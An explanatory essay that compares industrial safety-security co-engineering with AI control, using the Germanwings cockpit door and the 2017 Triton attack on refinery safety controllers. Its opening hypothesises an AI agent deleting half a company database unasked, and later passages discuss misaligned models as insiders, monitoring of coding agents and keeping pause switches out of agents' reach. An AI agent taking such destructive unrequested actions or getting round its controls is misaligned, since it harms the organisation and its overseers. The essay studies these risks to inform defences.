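# The boundary between AI control and security, seen through industrial safety-security co-engineering

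## What safety, security and AI control mean

Safety-security co-engineering means analysing and designing a system's safety and security together, so that measures for one do not defeat the other. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, which in engineering usually means harm from accidents and failures. Security is protection from unauthorised access, change, disclosure or loss, usually caused by a deliberate attacker. Chemical plants, aircraft and medical devices need both, and engineers have worked for decades on how to achieve them together. AI agents are models that carry out tasks on their own, with tools such as a code editor or a command line. AI companies now face a version of the same problem because they give these agents access to company code, data and computers.

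Suppose an AI agent with permission to edit a company's database deletes half of it without being asked. This could be a failure of safety, security, or both. It looks like an accident because nobody broke in and the agent's credentials were valid. But the agent chose its own steps, and if an employee had deliberately done the same, the security team would have handled the case.

People still dispute whether a misaligned model, meaning one whose goals or behaviour depart from what its developers intended, is closer to a faulty part or to an attacker, and practice so far does not settle the question. Google DeepMind has run a prototype monitoring system over a million coding-agent tasks. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) reports that most of the events it flagged involved no adversarial intent, because the agent had misread its task or was too eager to reach the user's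 goal. By that count, most of the problems are safety problems. But the company classifies the same events using a threat catalogue modelled on one from cybersecurity, and it treats its agents roughly as it would treat an employee who might go rogue.

### The basic terms

A hazard is a source of possible harm that requires no malicious intent, such as rising pressure in a gas pipeline. *Joint safety and security risk analysis in industrial cyber-physical systems* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) assigns hazards, including component failures and explosions, to safety, and threats such as cyberattacks to security. An intruder who raises the alarm threshold on the pipeline's pressure gauge is a threat. The rising pressure is still a hazard, and the pipe may burst only if both are present.

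A common distinction, which Karanikas (2018) traces through earlier work, treats intended harm as a security matter and unintended harm as a safety matter. This works well enough for burglary and corroded valves, but badly for the agent that deleted the database. People disagree about whether an AI agent can intend anything, and those who think it can would still have to find out whether this one intended the harm.

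A threat model describes who or what might attack, and with what access, abilities and aims. The nuclear industry has an unusually explicit one. Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had a "design basis threat" in its regulations, which describes the adversaries that a plant's defences must be able to stop. According to the Congressional Research Service (2012), it covers the number of attackers and their training, weapons and tactics, but the details are secret. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Access Control*, the industry's own account, describes the adversary in outline as a well-trained paramilitary force with automatic weapons and explosives, perhaps with help from someone inside the plant. The design basis threat also limits what the guards must prepare for, which matters if a plant faces a threat outside it.

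An insider is someone or something with authorised access that uses it in ways its owner did not approve. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses the word more broadly. Its *Insider Threat Mitigation* defines an insider as any person who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them, and the threat is that this person harms the organisation, intentionally or not. A waterworks technician who loads the wrong pump settings falls under this definition whether they do it by mistake or out of spite, so security already deals with some unintended harm. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) points out that most US government definitions, like CISA's, refer to a "person" and so leave out AI models.

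Defence in depth means using several overlapping defences so that one failure does not cause harm by itself. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends it in its 2023 guide to securing industrial systems. A US nuclear plant has three nested zones: a buffer region that the owner controls, a protected area open only to some employees and to monitored visitors, and a vital area with further barriers. An intruder who climbs the outer fence still has to get through the inner barriers. Defence in depth loses most of its value if one event can disable several layers at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. For example, if the cameras, locks and alarms all depend on one power supply, a power failure would disable all three.

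An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system has a stated property; a safety case is an assurance case about safety. *A Model-based Approach to Interdependency between Safety and Security in ICS* (Li and Hankin, 2015) uses a small pipeline run by an industrial control system (ICS) as its test case. Two sensors watch the pressure, a pump drives the fluid and a valve can block it, and both pump and valve must switch off when a sensor gives an abnormal reading. The claim in a safety case for this pipeline would be that the pipe will not burst, and the evidence would be records showing that the sensors read correctly, the commands arrive in time and the valve closes. The safety case would also assume that nobody is jamming the link between the control centre and the valve. The paper's model includes this assumption, since one of its conditions for safe running is that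 no attack has blocked the connections. A safety argument can thus depend on a security claim that the engineer who signs the argument may be unable to check.

### AI control and alignment

AI control means measures outside a model that limit the harm it could do if it were working against its developers. Alignment tries to give the model the right aims, mostly through training. Control is designed for the possibility that alignment has failed without anyone noticing.

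In Kahn (2026), *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI agents*, Rohin Shah, who leads the company's AGI safety and alignment team, contrasts control with alignment by asking how the company can limit the harm if alignment, the first line of defence, fails. Using control doesn't require believing that the model is hostile. Shah and Flynn compare it to the second set of pedals used by a driving instructor, who trusts the student but still keeps a foot near the brake.

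Shah told Kahn that AI control borrows heavily from security, which already deals with employees who might be malicious, but that AI differs systematically from humans. An agent can act much faster than a rogue employee, and at greater scale. The comparison with rogue employees also tends to obscure the fact that the developers built the AI they are guarding against. Safety engineering has long dealt with products that don't behave as their makers designed them to, so control shares much of its problem with safety, even though it takes most of its tools from security.

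### How co-engineering arose

Industrial control systems were once separate from other networks and ran proprietary protocols on specialised hardware. An attacker generally had to be on site, so safety engineers could leave intruders to physical security. According to NIST, operators then wanted remote access and links to their business systems, and the equipment came to run on standard computers, operating systems and network protocols. Someone who broke into the office network might now reach the controls of a valve. *A survey of approaches combining safety and security for industrial control systems* (Kriaa, Pietre-Cambacedes and colleagues, 2015) identifies this move to digital control as the source of new security threats to safety. Sun and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a computer worm aimed at Iran's nuclear programme and discovered in 2010, as an attack that exploited security holes to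 damage physical equipment.

Sun and colleagues observe that engineers in this field mostly began with a safety analysis and added security once the machines were on a network. As a result, researchers have done plenty of work extending safety methods to cover attacks, but much less that starts from security and examines how an attack would affect safety.

Academic interest began before most of the incidents, in the early 1990s according to Hänninen, Hansson and colleagues in *Inadequate risk analysis might jeopardize the functional safety of modern systems*. Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou (2013), in *Cross-fertilization between safety and security engineering*, reviewed the literature for ideas that had passed between the two fields, and they list defence in depth and the attack tree among them. An attack tree is the security counterpart of the fault tree, a diagram that breaks an accident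 down into the smaller failures that could cause it. Fault trees date from the early 1960s and attack trees from the 1990s, according to Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021) in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*.

Fault trees and attack trees look alike, but they combine probabilities differently. Suppose either of two independent events, with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2, is enough to cause an accident. A fault tree gives the accident a probability of 0.1 + 0.2 − (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.28, because either or both events may occur by chance. Kolb and colleagues note that the same junction in an attack tree takes the larger of the two values, 0.2, because an attacker can pick the more promising route. The lower figure doesn't mean that attacks are less of a risk than accidents, because it is only the probability that an attack succeeds once someone tries it, and nobody knows how often people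 will try. An analyst assessing an AI agent must first decide whether the agent would cause harm by mistake, which calls for the fault-tree calculation, or by choosing its route, which calls for the attack-tree calculation.

Industry has been slower than researchers to bring safety and security together. Hänninen and colleagues found that the two still had separate standards (the International Electrotechnical Commission, or IEC, publishes some for each) and independent processes, often handled by different teams and authorities. Bhosale (2026) still describes industrial risk assessment as manual and separate for the two. The theory is also unfinished. Kolb and colleagues compared fourteen modelling methods that claim to cover both fields, found that none had added anything new to represent how safety and security affect each other, and concluded that the exact nature of the interaction is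 "still ill-understood". AI companies that look to industry for help will find a lot of experience but fewer settled methods.

### Four relations in one locked door

Industry does have a usable way of sorting the interactions between safety and security measures. Li and Hankin report that Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou proposed it in 2010, and later surveys have kept it. The four possible relations are conflict (the technical papers say "antagonism"), conditional dependence, mutual reinforcement and independence. An office door with an electric lock and a card reader, which must open in a fire and stay shut to intruders, can illustrate all four.

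Conflict is the easiest to see, and it is what Kolb and colleagues mainly use their own locked door for. A locked door can trap people in a fire, and an unlocked one lets burglars in. In probabilities, two inequalities hold at once:

P(trapped in a fire | locked) > P(trapped in a fire | unlocked)

P(break-in | unlocked) > P(break-in | locked)

No setting of the lock is best for both safety and security, so the designer must decide beforehand whether it opens or stays locked when the power fails. Such conflicts are fairly common. Sun and colleagues mention a European luxury car that unlocks its doors after rolling over in an accident, which helps both rescuers and thieves. *Are safety and security in industrial systems antagonistic or complementary issues?* lists less obvious conflicts from industrial sites, including the risks of false alarms, security measures that complicate operating procedures,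 and the side effects of stacking barriers.

The usual remedy for the door is to connect the lock to the fire alarm, so that it releases when a detector senses a fire and otherwise stays locked. This removes much of the conflict but creates a conditional dependence, meaning that one property holds only as long as the other does. Kolb and colleagues describe an attacker who sets off a fire alarm to release a lock, and the Fire Science Show's *Integrating Fire Safety and Security Objectives with Stewe Gwynne and Aoife Hunt* (2024) considers the worse possibility that the attacker uses a real fire as a decoy or a weapon. Conversely, anyone who can tamper with the lock's controller can hold the door shut during a fire, so safe escape now depends on the security of a small computer that the fire engineer may never have examined.

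In mutual reinforcement, or synergy, a measure taken for safety also serves security, or the reverse. A sensor that reports a propped-open door helps both the guards and the fire wardens, because burglars can enter through the door and smoke can spread through it. Sun and colleagues give the industrial example of a data centre's fire protection, which saves both the building and the data inside.

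Safety and security are independent when a measure for one does not affect the other. The lit exit sign above the door helps people find their way out and makes no difference to a burglar. Encrypting the card reader's log protects the staff's privacy and has no effect in a fire.

In practice, the boundaries between the four are less clear. Li and Hankin compute them from two scores. The safety score is the number of safe conditions a system meets minus the number of unsafe ones it meets, and the security score is calculated the same way. If a design change raises one score and lowers the other, it is a conflict. If it raises one without lowering the other, they call it mutual reinforcement. By that rule the exit sign would reinforce security, which it plainly doesn't. The scores also give every condition the same weight, whether it protects a life or a log file. The method is still a decent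 first check for conflicts, because it requires someone to list the safety and security conditions before changing anything.

The door's lock conflicted with fire safety until someone wired it to the alarm, and from then on the two depended on each other. How safety and security relate therefore depends on the particular design and conditions, so an engineer who resolves a conflict needs to check again what the solution now relies on.

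Any case, whether from a refinery or an AI company, can be compared with others by its threat model, who was responsible for the defence, and what argument anyone made that the system was safe. For the door, the main question about the threat model is whether the designers considered that somebody might set off the alarm on purpose. Responsibility is less clear, because the wire from the alarm to the lock falls between the fire officer's job and the security manager's, and each may assume that the other has checked it. The safety argument is probably a signed statement that the door opens in a fire, based on a test in which nobody was trying to keep it shut.

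## The locked cockpit door and the Germanwings crash

An airliner's cockpit door serves much the same purpose as the office door. It must keep attackers out but let help in if the pilots collapse. On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 was alone behind such a door when he set the aircraft to descend into the French Alps. The captain could not get back in, and all 150 people on board died.

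### A door built against hijackers

The *Final Report* (2016) of the BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigation agency, traces the door's design to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The US Secretary of Transportation formed a team of aircraft designers, airlines, pilots and flight attendants, who considered whether a stronger door would create safety problems. They judged these problems small compared with the danger of another intruder. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, agreed and was the first to require reinforced doors. International rules now say that the door of a large passenger aircraft must resist small-arms fire, grenade shrapnel and forced entry, and that either pilot must be able to lock and unlock it from their own station.

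On the Germanwings aircraft, an Airbus A320, three electrical catches locked the cockpit door as soon as it closed. The door had a keypad on the cabin side and was controlled by a three-position switch between the pilots. To request entry, a crew member typed the normal code, which sounded a buzzer in the cockpit for one second. The pilots could check a camera picture before holding the switch at UNLOCK. If nobody touched the switch, the door stayed locked.

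That default would be dangerous if the pilots had passed out, so the door also had an emergency code, which sounded the buzzer for fifteen seconds. If nobody in the cockpit responded in that time, the door unlocked for five seconds and the person outside could push it open.

A pilot could cancel either request by moving the switch to LOCK, which also disabled the keypad for five minutes. The pilot could renew the lock as often as they liked. Without this override, a hijacker who forced the emergency code out of a flight attendant would have had to wait only fifteen seconds for the door to open. A conscious pilot could therefore keep the door locked, but the emergency code would still open it if nobody in the cockpit responded.

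### Ten minutes behind the door

The captain left the cockpit at 9:30 UTC, with the aircraft cruising at 38,000 feet on its way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. Twenty-nine seconds after the door opened, the co-pilot lowered the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet, the lowest setting on an A320. The descent took about ten minutes.

The buzzer sounded once, for one second, four minutes after the captain had left the cockpit. After that, the voice recorder picked up four calls on the cabin interphone, repeated knocking, a muffled voice asking for the door to be opened and, in the last two minutes, what sounded like violent blows on the door. Air traffic controllers also called but got no answer. The aircraft hit the mountainside at 9:41, six and a half minutes after the buzzer sounded.

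Exactly what happened at the keypad is still uncertain. The BEA concluded that the single buzz was most probably a routine request, because the airline's crews normally tried the ordinary code first. The co-pilot may then have moved the switch to LOCK, which would explain why there was no second buzz. The investigators flew a similar aircraft to record the sound of the switch, but could not identify it on the Germanwings recording. Whether or not he used the switch, he did not open the door, and the override would have let him block the emergency code if the captain had tried it.

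The co-pilot may also have rehearsed on the outbound flight that morning. While the captain was out of the cockpit, the selected altitude went down to 100 feet several times without affecting the flight path. The aircraft transmitted this setting to the ground, but French controllers' screens did not yet display it.

### The same signals, opposite needs

The office lock could take a signal from the fire alarm, but the cockpit lock's only inputs were the code entered from outside and the switch inside. Those inputs can be the same in situations that call for opposite responses.

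| Outside the door | Inside the cockpit | Signals to the lock | What the door should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight attendant | Unconscious pilot | Emergency code, no reply | Open |
| Hijacker who has the code | Sound pilot | Emergency code, then LOCK | Stay shut |
| Captain | Pilot who means to crash | Emergency code, then LOCK | Open |

Any fixed rule based on these signals will either let a hijacker in or lock the captain out, so safety and security conflict here in the strict sense. The BEA found no technical fault that could have contributed to the crash of flight 9525, and the feature that kept the captain out was working as its designers intended.

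### Where the designers expected the attacker

In the door's threat model, the attacker was in the cabin. According to the BEA, neither the original designers nor the people who later refined the rules fully considered a threat from inside the cockpit. They did plan for a pilot who collapsed, in effect treating the pilot as a part that might fail. The emergency code protects against that failure, but it works only if the pilot inside does nothing.

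Aviation medicine relied on a similar assumption. Its "1% rule" for the acceptable risk of a pilot becoming incapacitated depends on a second pilot being able to take over. The second pilot can't do that if locked out, and may not be able to if the first is deliberately crashing the aircraft. For mental disorders that could lead to such an act, the BEA suggested a limit at least a hundred times stricter, 0.01%, but acknowledged that it might be hard to reach.

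There had been warnings before the Germanwings crash. In 1994 a Royal Air Maroc captain deliberately flew a plane into the ground, killing 44 people. In November 2013, when reinforced doors were already in general use, a LAM Mozambique flight descended into the ground, killing 33 people. The captain was alone in the cockpit, and someone was knocking to get in. The official report on the LAM crash is dated March 2016, a year after the Germanwings crash.

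### Why the BEA left the door alone

The BEA considered several other designs: a fingerprint reader that could admit flight crew in an emergency, a key that a pilot could take when leaving the cockpit, and a reinforced door set further back so that a lavatory was on the pilots' side. It wrote that "a door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides". It recommended none of these designs, because each would either weaken security or add cost with little or no security benefit, and it considered attacks by outsiders the greater threat.

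One of the earlier incidents it lists supports its doubts about fingerprints. In March 2012 a JetBlue captain became incoherent in flight and left the cockpit. The first officer brought in an off-duty captain to help, and passengers restrained the incoherent captain after he tried to get back in with his code. A door that always opened for flight crew would probably have let him return to the controls.

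Whether the override saves lives overall depends on four quantities. Let *a* be how often an attacker with the emergency code faces a sound pilot, and *h* the chance that this attacker, once inside, destroys the aircraft. Let *s* be how often a pilot alone in the cockpit tries to crash while a colleague with the code is outside, and *r* the chance that the colleague, once inside, can prevent it. If the same number of lives is at stake each time, the override is worth having when

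a × h > s × r

The BEA in effect judged the left side to be larger, though it gave no figures. A 1999 EgyptAir crash is some evidence that *r* is well below 1. The captain got back into the cockpit and struggled against the relief co-pilot's inputs, but the aircraft still crashed, killing 217 people. Past hijackings are a poor guide to *a*, because attackers have more reason to try to get the emergency code if they know that the pilots can't override it.

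The BEA's judgement seems reasonable for the fingerprint reader and the key, but less convincing for moving the door. Moving it would not make hijacking easier, and the main drawback would be that passengers lose a lavatory. A German government task force suggested examining that option for future aircraft.

### A second person in the cockpit

Three days after the crash, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, or find an equivalent safeguard. In practice, a flight attendant usually enters when a pilot leaves. The attendant can't fly the aircraft but can open the door, and the BEA thought that having someone there might also interrupt the narrowed thinking common in suicidal people. But pilots had crashed aircraft with a colleague beside them, and the rule also gives another person access to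 the cockpit, which is itself a security risk.

Many pilots were unconvinced by the measures taken after the crash. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objected in *Minimum Occupancy of the Flight Deck* (2016) that the measures were not based on a thorough threat and risk assessment. German pilot and cabin crew unions suggested dropping the rule. OPSGROUP (2016), a flight-operations group, also complained that some cockpit jump seats were awkward to unfold.

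EASA relaxed the recommendation in July 2016 and left each airline to assess the risks and decide. It also told airlines to look at psychological screening and support for their crews, as AirlineGeeks' *EASA Releases New Advisory On Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* reported. EASA's later account, *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026), says only that the agency revised the text after seeking feedback from those affected. Incidents involving the attendants don't seem to have prompted the change, since an EASA task force had found no reports of any in 2015.

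That 2026 bulletin, issued on 18 May, restored the original recommendation. The measure was introduced because of a suicidal pilot, but EASA now gives more weight to the risk of a pilot falling ill while alone. It cites experience in the United States, China and Japan, where the practice is mandatory, and at European airlines that had kept it voluntarily. It judged that any new safety risks had not outweighed the risk of a pilot being locked out. The measure is a synergy because it serves both safety and security, although it works much better against illness than malice, since the attendant may only need to open the door and call for help when a pilot is ill.

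Keeping a second person in the cockpit mainly takes staff time and training. The attendant needs to know how to work the door and stay clear of the controls. The cabin is one person short in the meantime, so EASA advises against sending senior cabin crew. The two-person recommendation is not binding, and an airline can do without the second person if it shows its national authority that another arrangement is equally safe.

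### Finding the problem before the flight

All eleven of the BEA's recommendations concerned pilots' health and its consequences. The co-pilot had suffered severe depression in 2008 and 2009, and his medical certificate would become invalid if the depression returned. He developed new symptoms in December 2014 and saw several doctors. Two weeks before the crash, one diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended hospital treatment. None of the doctors told the airline or the authorities. Under German law, doctors who broke confidentiality faced up to a year in prison, and the exception for imminent danger was vague.

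The system therefore relied on the co-pilot to report himself, and he had strong reasons not to. He had borrowed about €41,000 for his training. If he lost his licence permanently, the company's insurance would make a one-off payment of nearly €59,000, but he had no insurance against losing his future income.

The BEA wanted closer follow-up of pilots with a history of mental illness, clearer rules on when doctors may inform the authorities, and more financial protection for pilots who lose their licences. It also promoted peer-support programmes, where pilots can confide in other pilots. Germanwings already had such programmes, but the investigators found no record that the co-pilot had used them. Most specialists they consulted opposed extensive psychiatric testing for every pilot, partly because patients can hide an illness.

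These measures address the threat inside the cockpit at its source, but they reduce pilots' privacy and cost airlines money. They depend on pilots trusting that an admission won't end their careers, so harsher screening could make the problem worse. Reform is still under way in the United States, where the Senate voted in September 2026 to spend $15 million a year on changing pilot medical certification, according to AirPro News' *Senate Passes FAA Mental Health in Aviation Act S. 3257* (2026).

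### More protection against outsiders

The United States has also kept working on the threat from the cabin. Even a strong cockpit door has to open for meals and lavatory breaks, and an attacker could rush in then. An FAA rule in the Federal Register (2023), which carries out a 2018 law, requires new airliners to have a second barrier that the crew closes and locks before opening the cockpit door in flight. The barrier only has to delay an attacker until someone can shut the cockpit door.

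The FAA estimated that each barrier would cost $35,000. It estimated the present value of the total cost, including training and other expenses, at $236.5 million with a 7% discount rate, or $505 million with a 3% rate. It later postponed the August 2025 deadline by a year because airlines wanted more time to train crews, and FlightGlobal reported that Horizon Air was seeking another year. In August 2026 the largest US pilots' union asked the FAA to also require barriers on aircraft already in service (Kirby, 2026, *ALPA urges FAA to require secondary cockpit barrier retrofits*).

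The BEA had looked at one airline's version of a second barrier, a panel that closes off the area in front of the cockpit, and concluded that it would not have prevented the crash of flight 9525.

### Trusting whoever is inside

The lock let whoever was in the cockpit overrule anyone outside, on the assumption that vetting had already screened out dangerous pilots. The vetting was serious. In 2008 the future co-pilot was one of 384 trainee pilots whom Lufthansa, Germanwings' parent company, chose from 6,530 applicants, and doctors later examined him about once a year. Vetting makes a bad insider less likely, but it doesn't limit the harm one can do. An insider who also controls the override can use the defence against the people trying to stop them.

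This problem is worse with AI agents than with pilots. An airline vets each pilot individually and leaves one alone in the cockpit for only a few minutes at a time. An AI company may run many agents at once and give them access by design, so an insider acting against the company's wishes may not be rare. Adding a second agent is also less reassuring than adding a flight attendant, who is unlikely to share the co-pilot's illness. Two copies of one model may well share a flaw that could make both fail together, which is a common-cause failure.

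In another respect, AI companies have an easier problem than airlines. They can usually pause an agent and keep the pause switch out of its reach, whereas nobody can pause an aircraft in mid-air. Pilots also need to be able to lock out a hijacker, but few agents need the power to lock out the people who run them.

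## The 2017 attack on a petrochemical plant's safety controllers

Unlike an aircraft in flight, a refinery can be stopped. Large plants usually have a separate machine, the safety controller, that shuts the plant down automatically when the process becomes dangerous. In 2017 attackers put malicious software, which investigators named Triton or Trisis, on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Nobody was injured, and the plant discovered the software because it had bugs.

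### What a safety controller does

A plant's ordinary control system opens valves, runs pumps and keeps temperatures where the operators want them. Most of the time, the safety controller only monitors for unsafe conditions. If it detects one, it stops the process without waiting for a person. The energy news outlet E&E News compares it to a household circuit breaker.

Engineers design these controllers to fail predictably. According to *HatMan* (2017), a report by ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems, the controllers often have several main processors and constantly check themselves for faults. If the processors disagree, the controller treats this as a fault and shuts the plant down.

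The safety controller is separate from the control system because a fault in the control system may have caused the danger. Separation also makes sabotage harder. In *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe*, StJohn-Green and Wetherill (2019) imagine a disgruntled employee who would have to defeat both systems to make a storage tank overflow.

Safety engineers turn this separation into a number. Suppose, with invented figures, that pressure rises dangerously once every ten years and that the safety controller fails to respond one time in a thousand. The expected rate of accidents is then

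0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 per year

or one in 10,000 years. Multiplying like this is valid only if whatever raised the pressure has not also disabled the controller.

### The first shutdown

The US government did not name the plant when it brought charges, but Hart Energy and others identify it as Petro Rabigh, a complex on the Red Sea coast. Robert Lee, who runs the security firm Dragos, dates the first break-in to 2014. He told Rhysider, host of the podcast *Darknet Diaries*, that the attackers studied the safety system, left, and returned in 2017 with software made for it. Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) says the attackers were in the company's office network by May 2017, having got past a badly configured firewall.

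On a weekend evening in early June, a Triconex safety controller, made by the French company Schneider Electric, shut down part of the plant. Nobody could see why, because everything seemed to be working normally.

Accounts of the inquiry differ. Julian Gutmanis, an investigator who worked on the later shutdown, said Schneider took logs, checked the machine and blamed a mechanical failure. In Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019), Schneider replied that it had not been on site, and that the plant had removed the main processors and sent them to a laboratory in California. Cutting the power had cleared their memory, so the laboratory could only test whether they worked. It found no fault and sent them back. E&E News, relying partly on unnamed sources, reports that Schneider's specialists did run tests at the plant.

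Neither side claims that anyone looked for an intruder. Gutmanis said in CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019) that the June inquiry covered mechanics and engineering but not cybersecurity. The plant restarted after about a week.

The clean test result should have worried people more than a broken part would have, because it left the shutdown unexplained. The plant had seemed to be running normally when the controller stopped it, and the controller itself seemed sound. But nobody had yet seen malicious software aimed at a safety controller, so an engineer who suspected it in June 2017 would have had no precedent to cite. The mistake was understandable, but it gave the attackers two more months.

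### The second shutdown

At 7:43 p.m. on Friday 4 August, six Triconex controllers shut down. Control-room engineers again saw nothing unusual. Bugs in the malware had caused an anomaly that the controllers detected, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). Specifically, the program code had failed a check between the redundant processors.

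The plant was down for ten days. Idaho National Laboratory estimates the lost revenue at $938,000, which looks far too low for the complete shutdown it describes. E&E News reported that the company sold more than $9 billion of products a year, which is about $25 million a day.

This time the logs showed that someone had sent unapproved changes to the controllers on a weekend evening. Plant staff still described the trouble as mechanical when they asked for a security analyst to join a phone call. Gutmanis, who then worked in Saudi Arabia's oil industry, told Rhysider he was assured it was "not a big deal". When he heard about the shutdown and the odd logins, he asked to fly out.

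His team first suspected an insider, perhaps an operator or one of the many contractors on site. Using the plant's firewall records of successful and failed connections, they traced the attack to an outsider who had come in from the internet and reached a workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers. The investigators copied the workstation's contents, including the malware. When they checked the workstation again, someone had deleted the attack tools.

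By then managers had restarted the plant, so it was handling dangerous materials while investigators doubted its safety controllers. The affected controllers protected the burners and the sulphur recovery unit, where an accident could release hydrogen sulphide, a gas that can kill almost instantly. Naser Aldossary, another investigator, remembered walking outside and wondering whether he should be breathing the air. "We knew that we couldn't rely on the integrity of the safety systems," Gutmanis says in WaterISAC's *Inside Triton, the World's "Most Murderous" Malware*.

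The plant then hired the security firm FireEye to remove the attackers. When the plant changed passwords and added a second login step, the attackers found a way around it. According to the FBI, they also got back into a file server to learn how the plant had responded to the incident.

### Sanctions and an indictment

FireEye published its first account in December 2017 without naming the plant. Security Affairs reported that the firm had "moderate confidence" that the attacker was developing the ability to cause physical damage and had shut the plant down by accident. Marina Krotofil, who analysed the malware for FireEye, said that investigators never found a component that would cause the damage. They therefore infer the attackers' purpose from the target and from the effort needed to build malware that gave its users control of the safety controllers.

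In October 2018 FireEye linked the intrusion to the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics, a state institute in Moscow. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (2020) sanctioned the institute on 23 October 2020 for activities "undermining cybersecurity" on the Russian government's behalf. A US grand jury indicted one of its employees, Evgeny Gladkikh, in June 2021, and prosecutors unsealed the indictment on 24 March 2022.

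According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, Gladkikh and others designed Triton to let the refinery run unsafely while appearing normal. The indictment also alleges that they tried and failed to break into a US company that ran similar refineries. Gladkikh is charged with conspiring and attempting to damage an energy facility and with conspiring to commit computer fraud. He is presumed innocent. Lee's firm has declined to attribute the attack to any country, partly because he thinks private companies overstate their confidence in such judgements.

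### The network connection and the key

Connecting safety controllers to a network lets engineers change the controllers' programs from the control room and lets other computers collect their readings as they come in. ICS-CERT acknowledges that some plants may be unable to disconnect their controllers because other software depends on these data. But an attacker can also use the connection to reach the controllers. At the Saudi plant, convenient maintenance, which helps keep equipment safe, conflicted with security.

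The FBI recommends a one-way gateway, which lets data leave the safety network but lets nothing back in. This works fairly well for plants that only need the readings, but an engineer can't use it to reprogram the controller from elsewhere. The engineer has to use a workstation connected only to the safety network, and may have to walk to it.

Each Triconex controller already had a physical key switch to prevent unwanted changes. Nobody could load a new program over the network while the key was at RUN; an engineer first had to turn it to PROGRAM. The switch was hard to defeat from another country. It guarded against both careless and malicious changes, so it was a synergy between safety and security.

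Someone had left the keys on six controllers in the PROGRAM position. Reaching a controller from the control room took about ten minutes, according to Rhysider, and an engineer who followed the rules had to make the trip twice, first to turn the key and later to turn it back. Operators cleared daily alerts that the keys were in the wrong position. The attackers could overwrite only the controllers with the key at PROGRAM, so turning the keys back would probably have stopped this version of the attack.

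After the attack, ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018) and the FBI's notice both recommended an alarm on operators' screens whenever a key is at PROGRAM. That is sensible for a plant without one, but this plant's operators already had alerts and ignored them. The FBI also advised auditing the keys regularly, which addresses the actual failure better because an auditor has to go and look at the keys.

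The key offers limited protection even when people use it properly. Some plants must reprogram their controllers often, so they can't always leave the key at RUN. Once Triton was in a controller's memory, the attackers could use it whatever the key's position, so turning the key back to RUN would have looked reassuring without removing their control.

### How the shutdown exposed the attackers

The self-checks that stopped the plant in August were designed to catch faulty hardware, but here they caught faulty malware. This is the clearest synergy between safety and security in the case. The controller didn't have to distinguish a fault from an attack because stopping was the safe response to both, whereas a cockpit door has no single response that is safe in both situations.

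The plant was still lucky that the malware malfunctioned, because that was how the checks detected it. A version without the bugs might have stayed in memory undetected, and ICS-CERT warned in 2017 that the malware's makers could well have fixed the bugs already. An attacker can also exploit fail-safe behaviour by deliberately triggering shutdowns to cost the plant money.

The June shutdown also shows how repair can conflict with investigation. Removing a suspect part and sending it for testing is ordinary engineering practice, but here cutting the power wiped the memory that would have held the malware, so the laboratory had nothing to find. Cutting the power probably also removed any malware from the controller, but the attackers were still in the network and could try again.

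### Who should have noticed

Plant engineers, IT security staff and the vendor, Schneider, each held part of the evidence. The engineers were responsible for the safety controllers, which Dark Reading notes security teams do not usually handle. They knew about the unexplained shutdown, and the operators had the alerts about the keys. The IT staff were in a position to see suspicious traffic between the office and plant networks, and the company's antivirus software had flagged a tool for stealing passwords. Schneider knew that the processors from the June shutdown were not faulty.

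Put together, this would have looked alarming. Idaho National Laboratory counted 41 signs that the attackers' methods produced before the August shutdown and judged 14 of them relatively easy to notice. It estimated that spotting these earlier could have cut the time to understand the attack to under ten days. The estimate benefits from hindsight, since the lab's analysts knew which signs mattered, while the plant's staff had to pick them out of everything else on their screens.

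Gutmanis said that the plant had a secure design on paper, but the firewall between the two networks was badly configured. Phil Neray of the security company CyberX told Dark Reading that nobody had clearly defined which team had to make sure that the security controls were in place and working. Each team could see part of the system as the other's responsibility, with the controllers regarded as engineering equipment and the firewall as an IT matter.

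There was a second gap in June, when nobody was responsible for asking whether a person might have caused the shutdown. The engineers wanted to know whether the plant was fit to restart, and the laboratory tested whether the processors worked. Both tasks were reasonable, but people could do them correctly without finding the attack.

Gutmanis puts much of the blame for the June inquiry on Schneider. Schneider's Gary Williams, in Control Engineering's *Advice from the Triton cybersecurity incident*, stresses the several security lapses that let attackers reach a controller model dating from 2001. Each has an interest in his version, since Schneider sells the controllers and Gutmanis was about to join Dragos, which sells industrial security. Both are probably partly right. Schneider was badly placed to diagnose an intrusion from processors without memory, but it knew its product better than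 anyone and could have told the plant that a clean result did not explain the shutdown.

The division continued during the response. Gutmanis complained that his team shared its findings with Schneider but got little in return. Schneider said the plant had told it to communicate only with FireEye.

StJohn-Green and Wetherill would include security specialists in the meetings where engineers look for hazards, and safety engineers in discussions of network defences. A narrower rule might have been enough here. If a safety controller stopped the plant and nobody could explain why, someone from security would investigate before anyone cut the power or restarted the process. The plant would lose production time whenever the cause turned out to be innocent, as it usually would.

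### What happened to the safety argument

A safety argument that counts the controller as an independent layer makes assumptions about people as well as components. StJohn-Green and Wetherill list some of them: that component failures are random and independent, that the system stays much as its designers left it, and that the people who interact with it are honest. An attacker can violate all three at once.

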